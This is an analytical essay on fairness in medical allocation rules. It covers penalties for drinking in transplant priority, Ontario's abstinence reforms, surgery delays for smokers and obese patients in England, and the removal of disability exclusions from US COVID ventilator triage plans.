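*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) is the closest application to triage. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a minimum standard called benefit fairness, which requires that among patients with the same expected benefit, the chance of treatment not depend on a protected attribute such as sex. They tested it on the records of 50,827 intensive care patients in Boston, 5,404 of whom received mechanical ventilation. Doctors ventilated men more often than women, by about 2.2 percentage points, and they attributed 1.6 of those points to a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely to be ventilated at every level of estimated benefit. When the researchers reassigned the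 same number of ventilators by estimated benefit, the direct effect fell to 0.1 points.

The measure of benefit was the patient's blood oxygen over the next three hours, which is a weak proxy for survival, and the doctors may have acted on facts that the analysis left out. The same method could test for a penalty on drinking, but this would be harder because an analyst would need to adjust for causes of drinking, such as poverty.

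### A worked example

Three hypothetical patients need the same treatment equally urgently. The rule scores each patient by the predicted gain in five-year survival, in percentage points, and subtracts a flat 15 points if the patient has a history of heavy drinking.

| Patient | History | Survival with treatment | Survival without | Predicted gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing relevant | 85% | 25% | 60 | 60 |
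| B | Drank heavily | 75% | 18% | 57 | 42 |
| C | Genetic condition | 75% | 18% | 57 | 57 |

B and C have the same outlook, so the 15-point gap between them is the penalty. With benefit held at 57, the formula likewise gives a score of 42 with the drinking and 57 without it. B scores 18 points below A, but only 3 of those points reflect a smaller gain from treatment.

The penalty harms patients as a group. Suppose a fourth patient, D, has a predicted gain of 45 points. This rule ranks D above B, although B would gain 12 points more. A hospital that made the same choice 100 times would expect 12 fewer people to be alive after five years.

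### The five checks

These questions can expose a penalty before anyone writes code:

1. Would a patient with the same outlook from a blameless cause rank the same?
2. If the behavior proved to improve the outlook, would the rule raise priority?
3. Does the reduction end when the risk ends?
4. Is the reduction no larger than the measured effect?
5. Does the rule treat equally risky but respectable behaviors alike?

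The comparison with a blameless patient is the easiest check to run. A tester copies B's record, replaces the drinking with a genetic condition that gives the same prediction, and compares the scores. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* discusses a similar pair of liver patients. Both are twice as likely as average to reject the organ, one because of their immune system and the other because they are likely to miss their medication. The paper finds no morally relevant difference between them and concludes that they should rank alike.

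Public opinion can depart from that standard in either direction. In the same paper's survey of 172 British adults, 91.9% accepted lower priority for a patient with the immune problem, but only 69.8% of a separate group accepted it for a patient likely to miss medication. Respondents were therefore more lenient when the cause was behavior. But the question concerned predicted conduct, and people may judge past conduct more harshly. Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients, one of which had a history of drinking or smoking and a worse prognosis. They gave that group 33% of the organs on average. They gave it significantly fewer when the behavior had caused the organ failure than when it had only worsened the prognosis, which suggests they were also responding to fault.

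One check is to ask what would happen if the behavior proved beneficial, which tests whether the medical reason is the real one. If new data raised B's predicted gain to 62, B should move ahead of A, but the flat deduction would leave B at 47, still in last place. In *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (1999) asked 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia a version of this question. The jurors were less willing to give hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people who ate high-fat diets, even when the drug users had better transplant outcomes than other patients. Unlike in the later experiment, it made no difference whether the behavior had caused the organ failure. The researchers concluded that many people simply consider such patients less worthy.

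A committee can apply this check by writing down in advance what it will do if the next analysis finds no effect, which was the result of the Korean study of drinking and kidney transplants. A deduction entered by hand stays the same until someone changes it. A trained model can have the same fault if its developers allow drinking to lower a prediction but never raise it.

A deduction for a risk should change with that risk. A deduction for the risk of relapse should shrink as the risk falls with years of sobriety, while a deduction for heart damage should depend on a measurement of the heart. Everett and colleagues asked doctors to choose between two patients with liver failure, a former drinker who had been sober for a year and a patient whose liver disease was unrelated to alcohol. Among Norwegian doctors, 50% chose the patient with the unrelated disease and 1% chose the former drinker;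 among British doctors, the figures were 37% and 4%. Most of the others would have tossed a coin or didn't know. The case description gave no survival figures, so some doctors may have been worried about relapse. A rule that gave the former drinker lower priority would need evidence that the risk after a year of sobriety is still large enough to matter.

Credit for quitting needs the same scrutiny. *Responsibility and Healthcare* (Davies, De Marco and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on kidney allocation by Lok Chan and colleagues, in which people placed particular importance on whether a patient stopped an unhealthy behavior after diagnosis, independently of the patient's responsibility for the earlier behavior. Stopping is useful evidence about the future, and a rule may count it for what it predicts. Any extra weight rewards good conduct and would disadvantage a patient who was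 diagnosed last week and has had no time to show a change in behavior.

The size of a reduction is easy to get wrong even with good data. In the table, B's chance of survival is 10 points lower than A's with treatment, but it is also lower without treatment, so B's gain is only 3 points smaller. A rule-maker who looked only at survival with treatment might wrongly deduct 10 points. The three-year death rates after pancreas transplants in people with and without alcohol use disorder could lead to the same mistake, because they don't show how either group would have fared without a transplant. The UK liver score avoids it by estimating survival both with and without a transplant.

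Another common risk is counting the same effect twice. B's predicted gain of 57 already accounts for the drinking, so nothing more should be deducted, and even a 3-point deduction would put B unfairly behind C. A 3-point deduction would be right only if the model knew nothing about the drinking and had predicted 60. Checking the size of the deduction also catches a rule that passes the comparison with a blameless patient only because it penalizes both patients. If the rule-maker subtracted 15 points from C as well as B, the two would rank the same, but both would be 15 points too low.

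Comparing a criterion with respectable behaviors is a way to find risks that the rule-maker never thought to include. In the survey by Everett and colleagues, most doctors in both countries would lower priority for smoking, drug abuse and excessive drinking, but most would not do so for lack of exercise, poor nutrition or high-risk sports. The British figures may be unrepresentative, since only 6% of the doctors invited took part. Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors may see a more certain and direct link between the first group of behaviors and ill health. That could justify different deductions, but only if the measured effects differ. Suppose two kidney recipients are each likely to miss one dose in ten of their anti-rejection drugs, one because of drinking and the other because of business travel. If the missed doses do the same harm, the deductions should be the same. A hospital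 may break this rule unintentionally, because medical records usually mention drinking but seldom business trips.

### Limits of the checks

A rule can pass all five checks and still be unfair if earlier mistreatment has affected the outcome data. Suppose B's predicted gain is 3 points lower than A's, and 2 of those points are due to clinics offering former drinkers fewer follow-up appointments. The rule would still pass, with all 3 points counted as a real difference in benefit. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) notes that systematic biases in health data have made fairness methods less useful in practice.

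As a partial remedy, Plecko and Bareinboim propose estimating what the benefit would have been without the unfair influence. In their invented example of cancer surgery, regular screening leads to earlier diagnosis in women, so they are less ill and gain less from surgery. When patients are ranked by benefit, the share of women treated is 50 percentage points lower than the share of men. If the hospital considers that difference unfair, it can rank patients by an adjusted benefit instead. Men and women then receive surgery at the same rate, but some operations go to patients who will gain less from them. The adjustment might not have this drawback in B's case, because if the hospital can guarantee B normal follow-up this time, the higher estimate is also the more accurate forecast.

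Predictions also describe groups better than individuals. B's 57 is an average for people with similar records, and some of them will do as well as A. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* cites a model that predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant with a positive predictive value of 0.82, so about 18 of every 100 patients it flags don't return to harmful drinking. It argues that the standard score for the urgency of liver disease is no more accurate overall, and that using imperfect predictions still saves more lives than using none. This is fair, but the paper also recognizes that the errors feel different. A patient who loses a transplant over a predicted relapse and then stays sober for five years knows the prediction was wrong, whereas a patient with a predicted immune reaction may never find out.

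A rule that treats patients with equal expected benefit equally can also treat unequal shares of the people whom treatment would save. In the surgery example, the rule gives surgery to seven-eighths of the men whom it would save but only half of such women. Hospitals cannot correct this directly, because nobody can identify those patients in advance.

The checks also don't test the definition of benefit, since b in the formula is whatever number the developers supply. If they choose five-year survival, a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same predicted gain rank equally, but if they choose total years of life, the younger patient will usually rank higher. Neither choice appears as a direct effect of past conduct, and neither would a quality-of-life weight that lowers a disabled patient's predicted benefit before the checks begin.

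## Drinking, smoking and missed treatment as reasons to wait

For decades, many transplant programs made patients with alcohol-related liver disease stop drinking for six months before they could join the waiting list. The rule may be a sensible precaution, because heavy drinking can destroy a new liver, or it may be a penalty, because many people blame drinkers for their illness. Rules about smoking, weight and missed appointments raise the same doubt, but the best evidence is on the six-month rule, because since 2011 hospitals have published results for patients who received a liver without the six-month wait.

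The rule was never official policy in the United States. KFF Health News' *6 Months to Live or Die* traces it to informal practice in the 1980s. By the late 1990s, most US liver programs and insurers required it, according to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*. But the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that ran the national transplant system, never formally recommended it.

### The medical reasons for waiting

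A liver damaged by alcohol sometimes recovers once the patient stops drinking. A transplant would then expose the patient to major surgery and lifelong medication for little gain, and would use an organ that could have saved someone else. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* (Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 633 patients at 17 centers whose cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) had already caused complications such as internal bleeding or fluid in the abdomen. With abstinence, 31.1% recovered from those complications. In other studies, between 2% and 16% of candidates with alcohol-related disease improved enough to leave the waiting list. In one study of such patients, 76% had neither died of liver disease nor needed a transplant after five years.

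This reason concerns need, so it isn't punitive. But six months is an odd waiting period for it. In the study of 633 patients, 12.3% had recovered after one year and 33.8% after five. The standard definition of recovery requires at least twelve months without complications. Doctors can often tell sooner whether a patient is improving or getting worse, and some patients decline too fast to wait.

The wait also served as a test of sobriety, and early figures seemed to support using it that way. Moss and Siegler (1991), in *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, cite results from Pittsburgh, where 11.5% of all recipients with alcohol-related disease returned to drinking, compared with 43% of those who had been sober for less than six months. One-year survival was 74% in the whole group and 64% in the under-six-months group.

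Patients who return to drinking after a transplant might still gain many years of life, since by Moss and Siegler's own account it takes 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking to cause end-stage liver disease. In *Should Alcoholics Be Deprioritized for Liver Transplantation?*, Allhoff (2005) considered the medical case for lower priority weak even for patients who resume drinking. Later data support this view for some patterns of drinking and contradict it for others.

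### The argument from fault

Moss and Siegler, both physicians, acknowledged that surgeons could already get acceptable results in these patients, but argued that the patients should still rank below everyone else on the list because their liver failure was preventable.

Moss and Siegler accepted that alcoholism is a disease and did not hold anyone responsible for having it. They faulted drinkers for failing to seek treatment during the many years that alcohol takes to ruin a liver. They did not want to extend this reasoning to intensive care beds or blood products, because those were only moderately scarce. By contrast, US surgeons performed fewer than 2,000 liver transplants in 1989, and equal access for drinkers could have added more than 30,000 candidates a year. Moss and Siegler thought it fairer to give a child born with a fatal liver disease a first working liver than to give a drinker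 a second one. They also feared that the public would stop supporting transplantation if drinkers received more than half of the organs.

They made an exception for patients who had stopped drinking and had never been offered treatment. They also conceded that poor patients had a stronger claim than rich ones, since many treatment programs were closed to people without money or insurance. These concessions are fair, but they make the proposal very hard to carry out. A hospital would need to know what treatment each patient had been offered over two decades, and whether the patient could have paid for it and was well enough to accept it.

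The philosophers Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin replied in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They argued that if fault counts against drinkers, it must count against everyone on the list, and that transplant programs don't investigate other patients' faults and have no fair way to do so. They also rejected the medical case for excluding drinkers as a group, because carefully selected drinkers survived about as well as other recipients.

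The six-month rule is a poor way to apply even Moss and Siegler's principle. It allowed a patient who had refused treatment for twenty years to join the list after six months sober, on the same terms as anyone else, but excluded a patient who had never been offered treatment and had two months to live. Still, blame has helped to keep the rule in place. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* (Marot, Dubois and colleagues, 2018) includes the belief that the disease is self-inflicted among the reasons people give for the rule.

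### What happened when surgeons didn't wait

The strongest evidence comes from severe alcohol-related hepatitis, an acute liver inflammation that usually strikes people who have been drinking heavily until a few weeks before. Doctors treat it with steroids. If the steroids fail, 70% to 80% of patients die within six months, most of them in the first two months, according to *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation*. Most of these patients cannot complete a required six months of sobriety, however determined they are.

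In 2011 Mathurin and colleagues reported on 26 such patients in France and Belgium who received a liver without the wait. According to *Advances and Controversies in Acute Alcohol-Related Hepatitis*, 77% were alive after six months, compared with 23% of similar patients who had also not responded to steroids and did not get a transplant. Three of the 26 started drinking again. The study was not randomized, and the doctors chose their patients strictly, partly for their family and social support. The recipients may therefore have had somewhat better prospects from the start, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 54 percentage points when the disease kills so quickly.

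A larger US study later pooled 147 early transplants, which *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* says came from 12 centers. Survival was 94% after one year and 84% after three. Ferrarese and colleagues explain that later outcomes depended heavily on whether and when recipients drank. Five-year survival was 95% among those who abstained, 100% among those who began drinking late and not heavily, and only 62% and 53% in the two groups that drank early. Concern about drinking after a transplant is therefore medically sound, and Allhoff's reassurance doesn't hold for people who start again soon after the operation.

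Results from the same cohort are a good reason to treat these patients. After statistical adjustment, predicted five-year survival was 77% for recipients who kept drinking harmfully, 94% for those who drank harmfully and then stopped for good, and 93% for those who never drank harmfully.

Most recipients don't return to heavy drinking. A meta-analysis of 92 studies and more than 8,000 recipients, most of whom received their livers before early transplants became common, found that 22% drank at all and 14% drank heavily over an average of four years. Marot and colleagues also estimated 22% for patients with alcohol-related hepatitis, with a plausible range of 12% to 36%. Direct comparisons are less reassuring. QuickTrans, a prospective study in France and Belgium, was designed to show that early recipients did no worse on drinking than those who had waited. It did not show this, although survival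 was similar.

So early recipients may drink somewhat more, but a fixed wait is a bad way to find out which of them will. In *Outcomes following liver transplant for alcohol-associated liver disease*, the six-month cutoff flagged 72% of the recipients who went on to drink harmfully (its sensitivity), but also 56% of those who didn't (a specificity of 44%). If 14 of every 100 candidates would drink heavily, as in the large meta-analysis, the cutoff would hold back 10 of them, along with 48 candidates who would not.

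A systematic review of 22 studies likewise found the length of sobriety a poor predictor, though a few individual studies disagree. Where studies do find a link, *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* describes it as linear, so a patient sober for seven months is at only slightly lower risk than one sober for five. Other facts are more predictive. In one study, patients who had relapsed before had about three times the odds of harmful drinking. *Alcohol Consumption After Listing for Liver Transplantation*, a French study, found more drinking after the transplant among patients who drank while on the waiting list. It also distinguishes a single drink followed by a return to abstinence, which may do little harm, from sustained drinking of more than four drinks a day.

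### How practice changed

US programs have largely given up the fixed wait. *Transplant Center Attitudes Toward Early Liver Transplant for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease* (Mitchell, Herrick-Reynolds and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to the directors of 143 centers. All 56 centers that replied evaluated patients for early transplants. Centers that oppose the practice may have been less willing to answer, and evaluating a patient does not mean accepting one. In Canada, British Columbia dropped its fixed wait in 2019 (Vancouver Coastal Health, *Updated Liver Transplant Guidelines and Alcohol Abstinence*).

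Ontario's transplant agency tested the change first, in a pilot from May 2018 to March 2021 that combined early assessment with addiction treatment. Trillium Gift of Life Network's *Clinical Handbook for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease* (2023) reports 916 referrals, 516 consultations, 122 listings and 62 transplants. One year later, 91% of the recipients were alive, close to the usual figure for Canadian liver transplants. The agency was also under legal pressure, with two lawsuits challenging the rule's constitutionality when a committee recommended ending it in October 2020, according to CKPG Today's *Ontario ponders end to six-month abstinence requirement for liver transplants* (2020).

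The new Ontario rule replaced the wait with a set of conditions. Among other things, patients must be willing to abstain, accept addiction treatment if the team recommends it, have failed such treatment no more than once, and have stable housing and a dedicated support person. Under the 2023 version, a patient who did not meet these conditions could still join the transplant list after six months of sobriety. Trillium Gift of Life Network's *Ontario's Adult Referral and Listing Criteria for Liver Transplantation*, last updated in October 2025, omits that alternative but offers reassessment if the patient's circumstances change. For most patients the reform is clearly an improvement. But someone who has failed treatment twice, or who has no support person, can no longer join the list through sobriety alone.

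In October 2026, Ferrarese and colleagues concluded that the length of abstinence should not decide transplant candidacy on its own. They propose reassessing stable patients with cirrhosis after about three to six months, and considering a much faster transplant for selected patients with severe hepatitis who have not responded to drugs. National rules still differ. German guidance generally requires six months of complete abstinence before a patient with alcohol-related cirrhosis can join the waiting list, but experts review exceptions when the disease suddenly worsens.

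Reforming the transplant waiting list doesn't help patients whose doctors never refer them. *Missed Diagnosis in Alcohol‐Related Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites a finding that doctors had referred only 21% of eligible patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis to a transplant center. An auditor who looked only at the ranking of listed patients would miss the other 79%.

### The five checks applied to the six-month rule

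The fixed wait fails the comparison with a blameless patient, because someone whose liver is failing just as fast from an autoimmune disease can join the transplant list at once. A program could defend making the drinker wait if the drinker were likely to recover without a transplant, but the rule applies even when recovery is unlikely.

A fixed rule also doesn't change with the evidence. If early transplants produced better results than late ones, a program with such a rule would still make everyone wait. Ontario's agency, by contrast, collected data and changed its old rule.

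The rule partly meets the criterion that the reduction should end when the risk ends. The wait does end, and a patient who completes it carries no further penalty, which is better than a permanent deduction for a history of drinking. But the risk does not change in any particular way at six months. It may already be low in some patients after two months and remain high in others after a year.

The harm from waiting depends on the disease. A few months of observation does little harm to a stable patient who might recover, and may avoid an unnecessary operation. For a patient with severe hepatitis that has not responded to steroids, the wait is usually fatal, and its purpose is to guard against heavy drinking in perhaps one recipient in seven. The measured effects of a short period of sobriety are far too small to justify that wait.

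Ontario has dropped the wait for drinkers, but its current criteria still treat drinking more strictly than other risky behavior in some ways. Tobacco use is a relative contraindication, so a smoker may still qualify after a medical evaluation and a discussion of the added risk. The criteria also allow transplants for sudden liver failure caused by acetaminophen, a common painkiller, without the special conditions on treatment history and housing that drinkers face. Stricter conditions for drinkers may be reasonable, because alcohol damages the new liver directly. The treatment of drinkers who also smoke is harder to defend. The 2023 conditions for alcohol-related disease barred patients with another active substance use disorder but made exceptions for cannabis and tobacco. The 2025 version keeps only the exception for cannabis. Read literally, it counts tobacco addiction more heavily against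 a patient whose liver disease came from alcohol than against any other smoker.

The rule therefore partly passes one check and fails the other four. A narrower rule would pass all five. It would delay the transplant of any patient whose liver has a realistic chance of recovering and who can safely wait to see whether it does, whatever the cause of the disease.

### Missed treatment and missing caregivers

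Transplant programs also ask whether patients will follow their treatment and whether someone at home can help. Both questions are about the future, but there are problems with the facts that programs use to answer them.

US guidance has become more cautious about using patients' behavior to decide who gets a transplant. In the older version of its paper, reprinted in OPTN board documents, the OPTN ethics committee said that behavior that caused the organ failure should not be the sole basis for excluding anyone, but advised programs to consider transplants "very cautiously" for patients with a serious, documented record of non-compliance. In the 2021 revision, the committee still wants programs to take such a record into account, and suggests objective measures such as attendance at dialysis. It adds that programs should consider whether the patient has problems with transport, job security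 or money, and should help to solve them. On drinking and other harmful behavior, it says that any abstinence period should be objective and based on evidence, and that programs have an ethical duty to help patients overcome barriers to treatment.

Two hypothetical dialysis patients have each missed one session in ten. One lives two bus rides from the clinic and loses a day's pay for every visit. The other has a car and a flexible job, but doesn't think the sessions matter. Their attendance records are identical but predict different things about how they would manage after a transplant. A successful kidney transplant ends the trips to dialysis, so the first patient's main obstacle would mostly disappear, and the hospital could pay for a taxi to the remaining appointments. The second patient's attitude could affect whether they take their pills after the transplant. A rule that deducts points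 for missed sessions treats both patients alike, and so penalizes the first for being poor.

Participation in addiction treatment can be a proxy for money in the same way. Ferrarese and colleagues cite a six-center study from 2026 in which patients who took part in treatment were more likely to be waitlisted, although participation was not associated with drinking before or after the transplant. Inadequate insurance was one of the barriers to treatment. If those results hold up elsewhere, programs that give credit for participation are partly favoring patients with better insurance.

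The evidence for requiring a caregiver is thin as well. OPTN's committee found that social support was mostly associated with better quality of life after a transplant, and seldom with survival of the patient or the organ. It recognizes that selection may have distorted the research, because if programs turn away patients without support, nobody learns how those patients would have done. It concludes that life-saving care "should not be contingent upon demonstrating social support or relationships", and recommends assessing practical tasks instead, such as getting to appointments and sorting medication. A patient with no relatives nearby may manage these tasks well with a pill organizer, a visiting nurse and a volunteer driver. Ontario's requirement that patients with alcohol-related disease have a dedicated support person and stable housing conflicts with this advice.

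Ontario also excludes any patient with "previous documentation" of unwillingness or inability to follow medical advice. The clause has no time limit, so it would cover someone who ignored a doctor's advice ten years ago and has followed it ever since.

### Delayed surgery for smokers and obese patients in England

Local parts of the English National Health Service have used similar waits for routine surgery. The best-known case is the Vale of York. In 2016, the body that bought hospital care for the area announced that it would postpone non-urgent operations by up to a year for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and by up to six months for smokers. Patients could shorten the delay by losing a tenth of their weight or by not smoking for eight weeks. The organization was in financial difficulty at the time.

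The eight smoke-free weeks have a sound medical purpose. The World Health Organization reported in 2020 that smokers who quit about four weeks or more before surgery have fewer complications, including wound infections and heart and lung problems. It is therefore reasonable to ask a patient to stop smoking before a hip replacement, and to help them do it, as long as the operation can wait.

Once it is clear that the patient isn't going to stop smoking, the rest of the delay does not make the operation safer. A smoker who could not quit would get the operation after six months anyway, with the same risk from smoking as before and six more months of pain. The extra wait only moves the cost into a later budget, or removes it if the patient gives up or pays for private surgery.

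Obesity raises the risk of some complications, particularly at a high body mass index, but there is much less evidence that losing weight shortly before a joint replacement lowers that risk. A painful hip or knee also makes it hard to exercise. A one-year delay that ends whether or not the patient has lost weight has the same flaw as the six-month delay for smokers. In 2022, NICE advised doctors not to exclude people with osteoarthritis from referral for joint replacement because of smoking or obesity.

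Whether a delay is useful depends on what changes during the wait. A system could postpone surgery for a smoker who has set a date to quit, and end the postponement after eight smoke-free weeks or as soon as the attempt fails. It would need the date the patient last smoked. Many records list only "smoker" or "former smoker", which isn't enough for a rule to separate useful delays from useless ones.

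### Software that predicts drinking or reads transplant notes

If a fixed wait predicts drinking badly, a trained model might do better, but the results so far are poor. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a review from October 2026, describes a model that used data on 116 recipients from 10 centers, 34 of whom drank harmfully after the operation. The model reached an AUC of 0.93 on the patients used to train it but only 0.692 on others. The reviewers suspect extreme overfitting, meaning that the model had largely learned chance patterns in its small training group. Even in training, it identified only 57.3% of the harmful drinkers.

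Ferrarese and colleagues discuss two simple scores, SALT and HRAR, that add up facts about a patient's drinking history and earlier treatment. Low scores may help to identify patients who are unlikely to drink harmfully, but high scores often wrongly predict harmful drinking, so neither score should decide candidacy alone. It might be fairer to use such tools differently, so that a low score could speed up a listing and a high score could lead to more addiction treatment with no loss of priority.

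More data might improve the models but also put poor patients at a disadvantage. *Multifactor Risk Stratification for Post‐Transplant Alcohol Relapse* combines length of sobriety with psychological, social and economic factors. Economic hardship may well help to predict drinking, but a ranking that used it would give a poor patient lower priority than a rich one with the same drinking history. If hardship raises the risk of relapse by keeping people out of treatment, the hospital could reduce that risk by providing the treatment.

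Many hospitals check for recent drinking by measuring phosphatidylethanol, which forms in red blood cells when a person drinks and stays detectable for weeks. Donated blood can contain it, so a sober patient may test positive for more than two weeks after a transfusion. Patients with failing livers often need transfusions. Software that uses the result without the transfusion record could wrongly flag such a patient as drinking and lying about it.

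Language models can now extract social facts from clinical notes. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) used a version of GPT-4 to gather information on 23 factors, such as substance use, caregivers, housing and mental health, from the psychosocial evaluations of patients assessed for liver transplants at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. The main analysis covered 3,704 patients.

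Social workers and a transplant clinician checked the model's answers for a sample of 101 patients. They agreed with the model 85.9% of the time on average, so it got about three of the 23 factors wrong per patient. It did best on unstable housing, at 98%, and worst on the patient's insight into their own disease, at 70%. That difference matters for a ranking rule because housing is a fairly plain fact, while "insight" is a judgment that a social worker formed in conversation and the model then inferred from the wording. The model also extracted suspected dishonesty, which is a judgment of character.

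Robitschek and colleagues found that major factors, including gaps in social support and recent substance use, were each associated with a 5 to 14 percentage point lower probability of joining the waiting list, an effect similar in size to that of clinical measures. Women were 38.2% more likely than the average patient to have no identified main caregiver, but less likely to have a history of severe drinking. Indigenous and Pacific Islander patients were more than twice as likely as average to need help with transport, and 85.6% more likely to have a record of not following treatment. The study doesn't establish that the lack of transport caused the missed treatment, but a hospital should investigate whether it did before counting the record against anyone.

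The researchers wanted to show hospitals where help with caregivers, addiction and mental health would do most good. A program could just as easily use the same extracted facts to rank patients. If developers trained it on the hospital's past listing decisions, it would learn to mark patients down for having no caregiver, whether or not that had ever affected a transplant. It might also learn to mark down patients whose race was unknown or undisclosed. These patients were 13 percentage points less likely to join the list than otherwise similar patients, and clinical and social factors together explained only about a tenth of the overall gap between them and the average patient.

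## Disability in crisis standards of care

Counting a disability against a patient isn't punitive in the way that a penalty for drinking is, because a disability is not conduct, but it can be just as unjustified. The formula for a direct effect also applies when disability replaces behavior. If two patients have the same need and would gain the same from a ventilator, but the rule ranks the disabled one lower, disability has a direct effect on the ranking.

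Many US crisis standards of care for the COVID-19 pandemic had such effects. These standards are the official rules for rationing treatment when an emergency exhausts supplies or staff. Disability groups filed federal complaints about several of them. The outcomes are a useful guide for anyone writing a ranking rule, because many of the standards relied on scores that software could easily calculate.

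### How the plans ranked patients

A typical plan began by listing conditions that would exclude a patient from getting a ventilator during a shortage. Some of these conditions, such as a cardiac arrest that did not respond to treatment, were almost immediately fatal, but others, such as severe dementia, were not.

Clinicians then scored the remaining patients with SOFA, which rates dysfunction in six organ systems from 0 to 4 each: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. In an ordinary emergency department the sickest patients go first, but in these plans a high SOFA score usually lowered a patient's priority, on the reasoning that the patient would probably die even with a ventilator.

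Many plans also gave lower priority to patients with chronic illnesses that were likely to shorten their lives after discharge. Some did the same for patients who would probably need a ventilator for a long time or a lot of staff and equipment.

Suppose a plan gives 1 priority point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11, and 4 points for 12 or more. It adds 2 points for a major chronic illness, and the patient with the lowest total goes first. A patient with severe heart failure and a SOFA score of 7 has 4 points. A patient with no chronic illness and a SOFA score of 10 has 3 points and gets the ventilator, even though the higher SOFA score predicts a greater risk of dying in the hospital.

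Pietrini, Lavazza and Farina (2022), in *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*, cite a review from early 2020 that found public ventilator guidelines in 26 states. The guidelines in 11 of those states excluded some adults. Eight states excluded people with severe, irreversible neurological injury or disease, and three excluded people with severe dementia.

*No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) summarizes a survey of hospitals with bioethics programs, half of which had no official policy yet. Of the existing policies, 95% used SOFA, 38.5% considered resource conservation, and only 26.9% specified that disability should not decide who got a ventilator.

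### Alabama's ventilator plan

Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010) was an annex to the state's emergency operations plan. It was meant for an event such as a virulent influenza pandemic, and hospitals were to use it only after the governor had proclaimed an emergency.

The plan told hospitals not to offer ventilators to patients with any of a long list of conditions. According to the magazine Government Technology, the list included cardiac arrest, severe trauma, dementia, metastatic cancer, severe burns and end-stage organ failure. It also included severe impairment from "static or progressive neurological disorders". For example, the plan stated that people with "severe mental retardation", an outdated term for severe intellectual disability, "may be poor candidates for ventilator support".

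The word "static" is a problem because a stable, lifelong disability need not affect whether someone survives pneumonia, whereas a progressive disease may kill a patient soon whatever the hospital does.

*Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* (Felt, Mitcham et al., 2021) quotes the sentences that followed. The plan acknowledged that people with intellectual disabilities now live into their seventh decade on average, and that people with significant neurological impairments can lead happy and productive lives. It then told clinicians to assess how well such patients had functioned before the illness in every domain of life, including the social, intellectual and professional. Felt and colleagues point out that these instructions contradict each other. The passage also gave no evidence that ventilators work less well for people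 with intellectual disabilities. A patient's professional life has little to do with surviving pneumonia, just as it had little to do with surviving dialysis in Seattle.

On March 24, 2020, The Arc of the United States and a state advocacy group filed a complaint with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they alleged violations of the Americans with Disabilities Act, the anti-discrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. Four days later, the office issued a bulletin reminding hospitals that they could not deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgments about a disabled person's relative worth.

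The case ended on April 8, only 15 days after the complaint. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the state had released new guidelines in February, but the 2010 plan was still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether any of it still applied. Alabama agreed to remove the links, to state publicly that the plan was not in effect, and to keep similar provisions and strict age cutoffs out of future guidelines. The office closed the case without a finding of liability, so it did not establish that the 2010 plan was illegal.

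The new guidelines were much vaguer. Felt and colleagues found that they repeatedly stated commitments to equity and non-discrimination but included no detailed protocol to replace the old one. The guidelines gave priority to the patients treatment was most likely to save. Felt and colleagues consider this sound in principle, but it does not stop clinicians from assuming that disabled patients are less likely to survive.

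Two weeks after the resolution, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program (2020) asked the governor for more specific protections. It wanted hospitals to adjust SOFA and similar tools for particular disabilities, and to judge recovery by whether patients returned to their usual condition. For example, a person who needed help dressing before catching pneumonia should not rank lower for needing the same help afterwards.

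### What other states changed

The civil rights office's first agreement after Alabama was narrow. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that the state stopped automatically lowering the priority of people with listed disabilities and began requiring an individual assessment of each patient. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) and *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) later described much broader revisions.

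In January 2021, North Carolina and two regional health groups in Texas adopted similar terms, and Arizona followed in May. Texas had no statewide standards, as the advocacy group Disability Rights Texas explains. The Bazelon Center, one of the legal organizations involved, describes Arizona's changes in its statement *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021).

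| Place and date | Exclusion by diagnosis | Long-term survival | Expected use of resources | Scores adjusted for disability | Patients' own ventilators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, April 2020 | Ended automatic lower priority | No change announced | No change announced | No change announced | No change announced |
| Tennessee, June 2020 | Ended | Ended | Ended where the reason is age or disability | Yes, where necessary | Protected |
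| Utah, August 2020 | Ended | Ended | Ended | Yes, where necessary | Protected |
| North Carolina and Texas regions, January 2021 | Ended | Ended | Ended | Yes, where necessary | Protected |
| Arizona, May 2021 | Ended | Ended | Ended | Yes | Protected |

Utah, North Carolina, the Texas groups and Arizona also adopted protections for patients' decisions about life-sustaining treatment. For example, hospitals could not impose blanket do-not-resuscitate policies or make further care conditional on an advance directive. In November 2020, Utah also dropped a tie-breaker based on age, according to the Center for Public Representation, which helped file many of the complaints.

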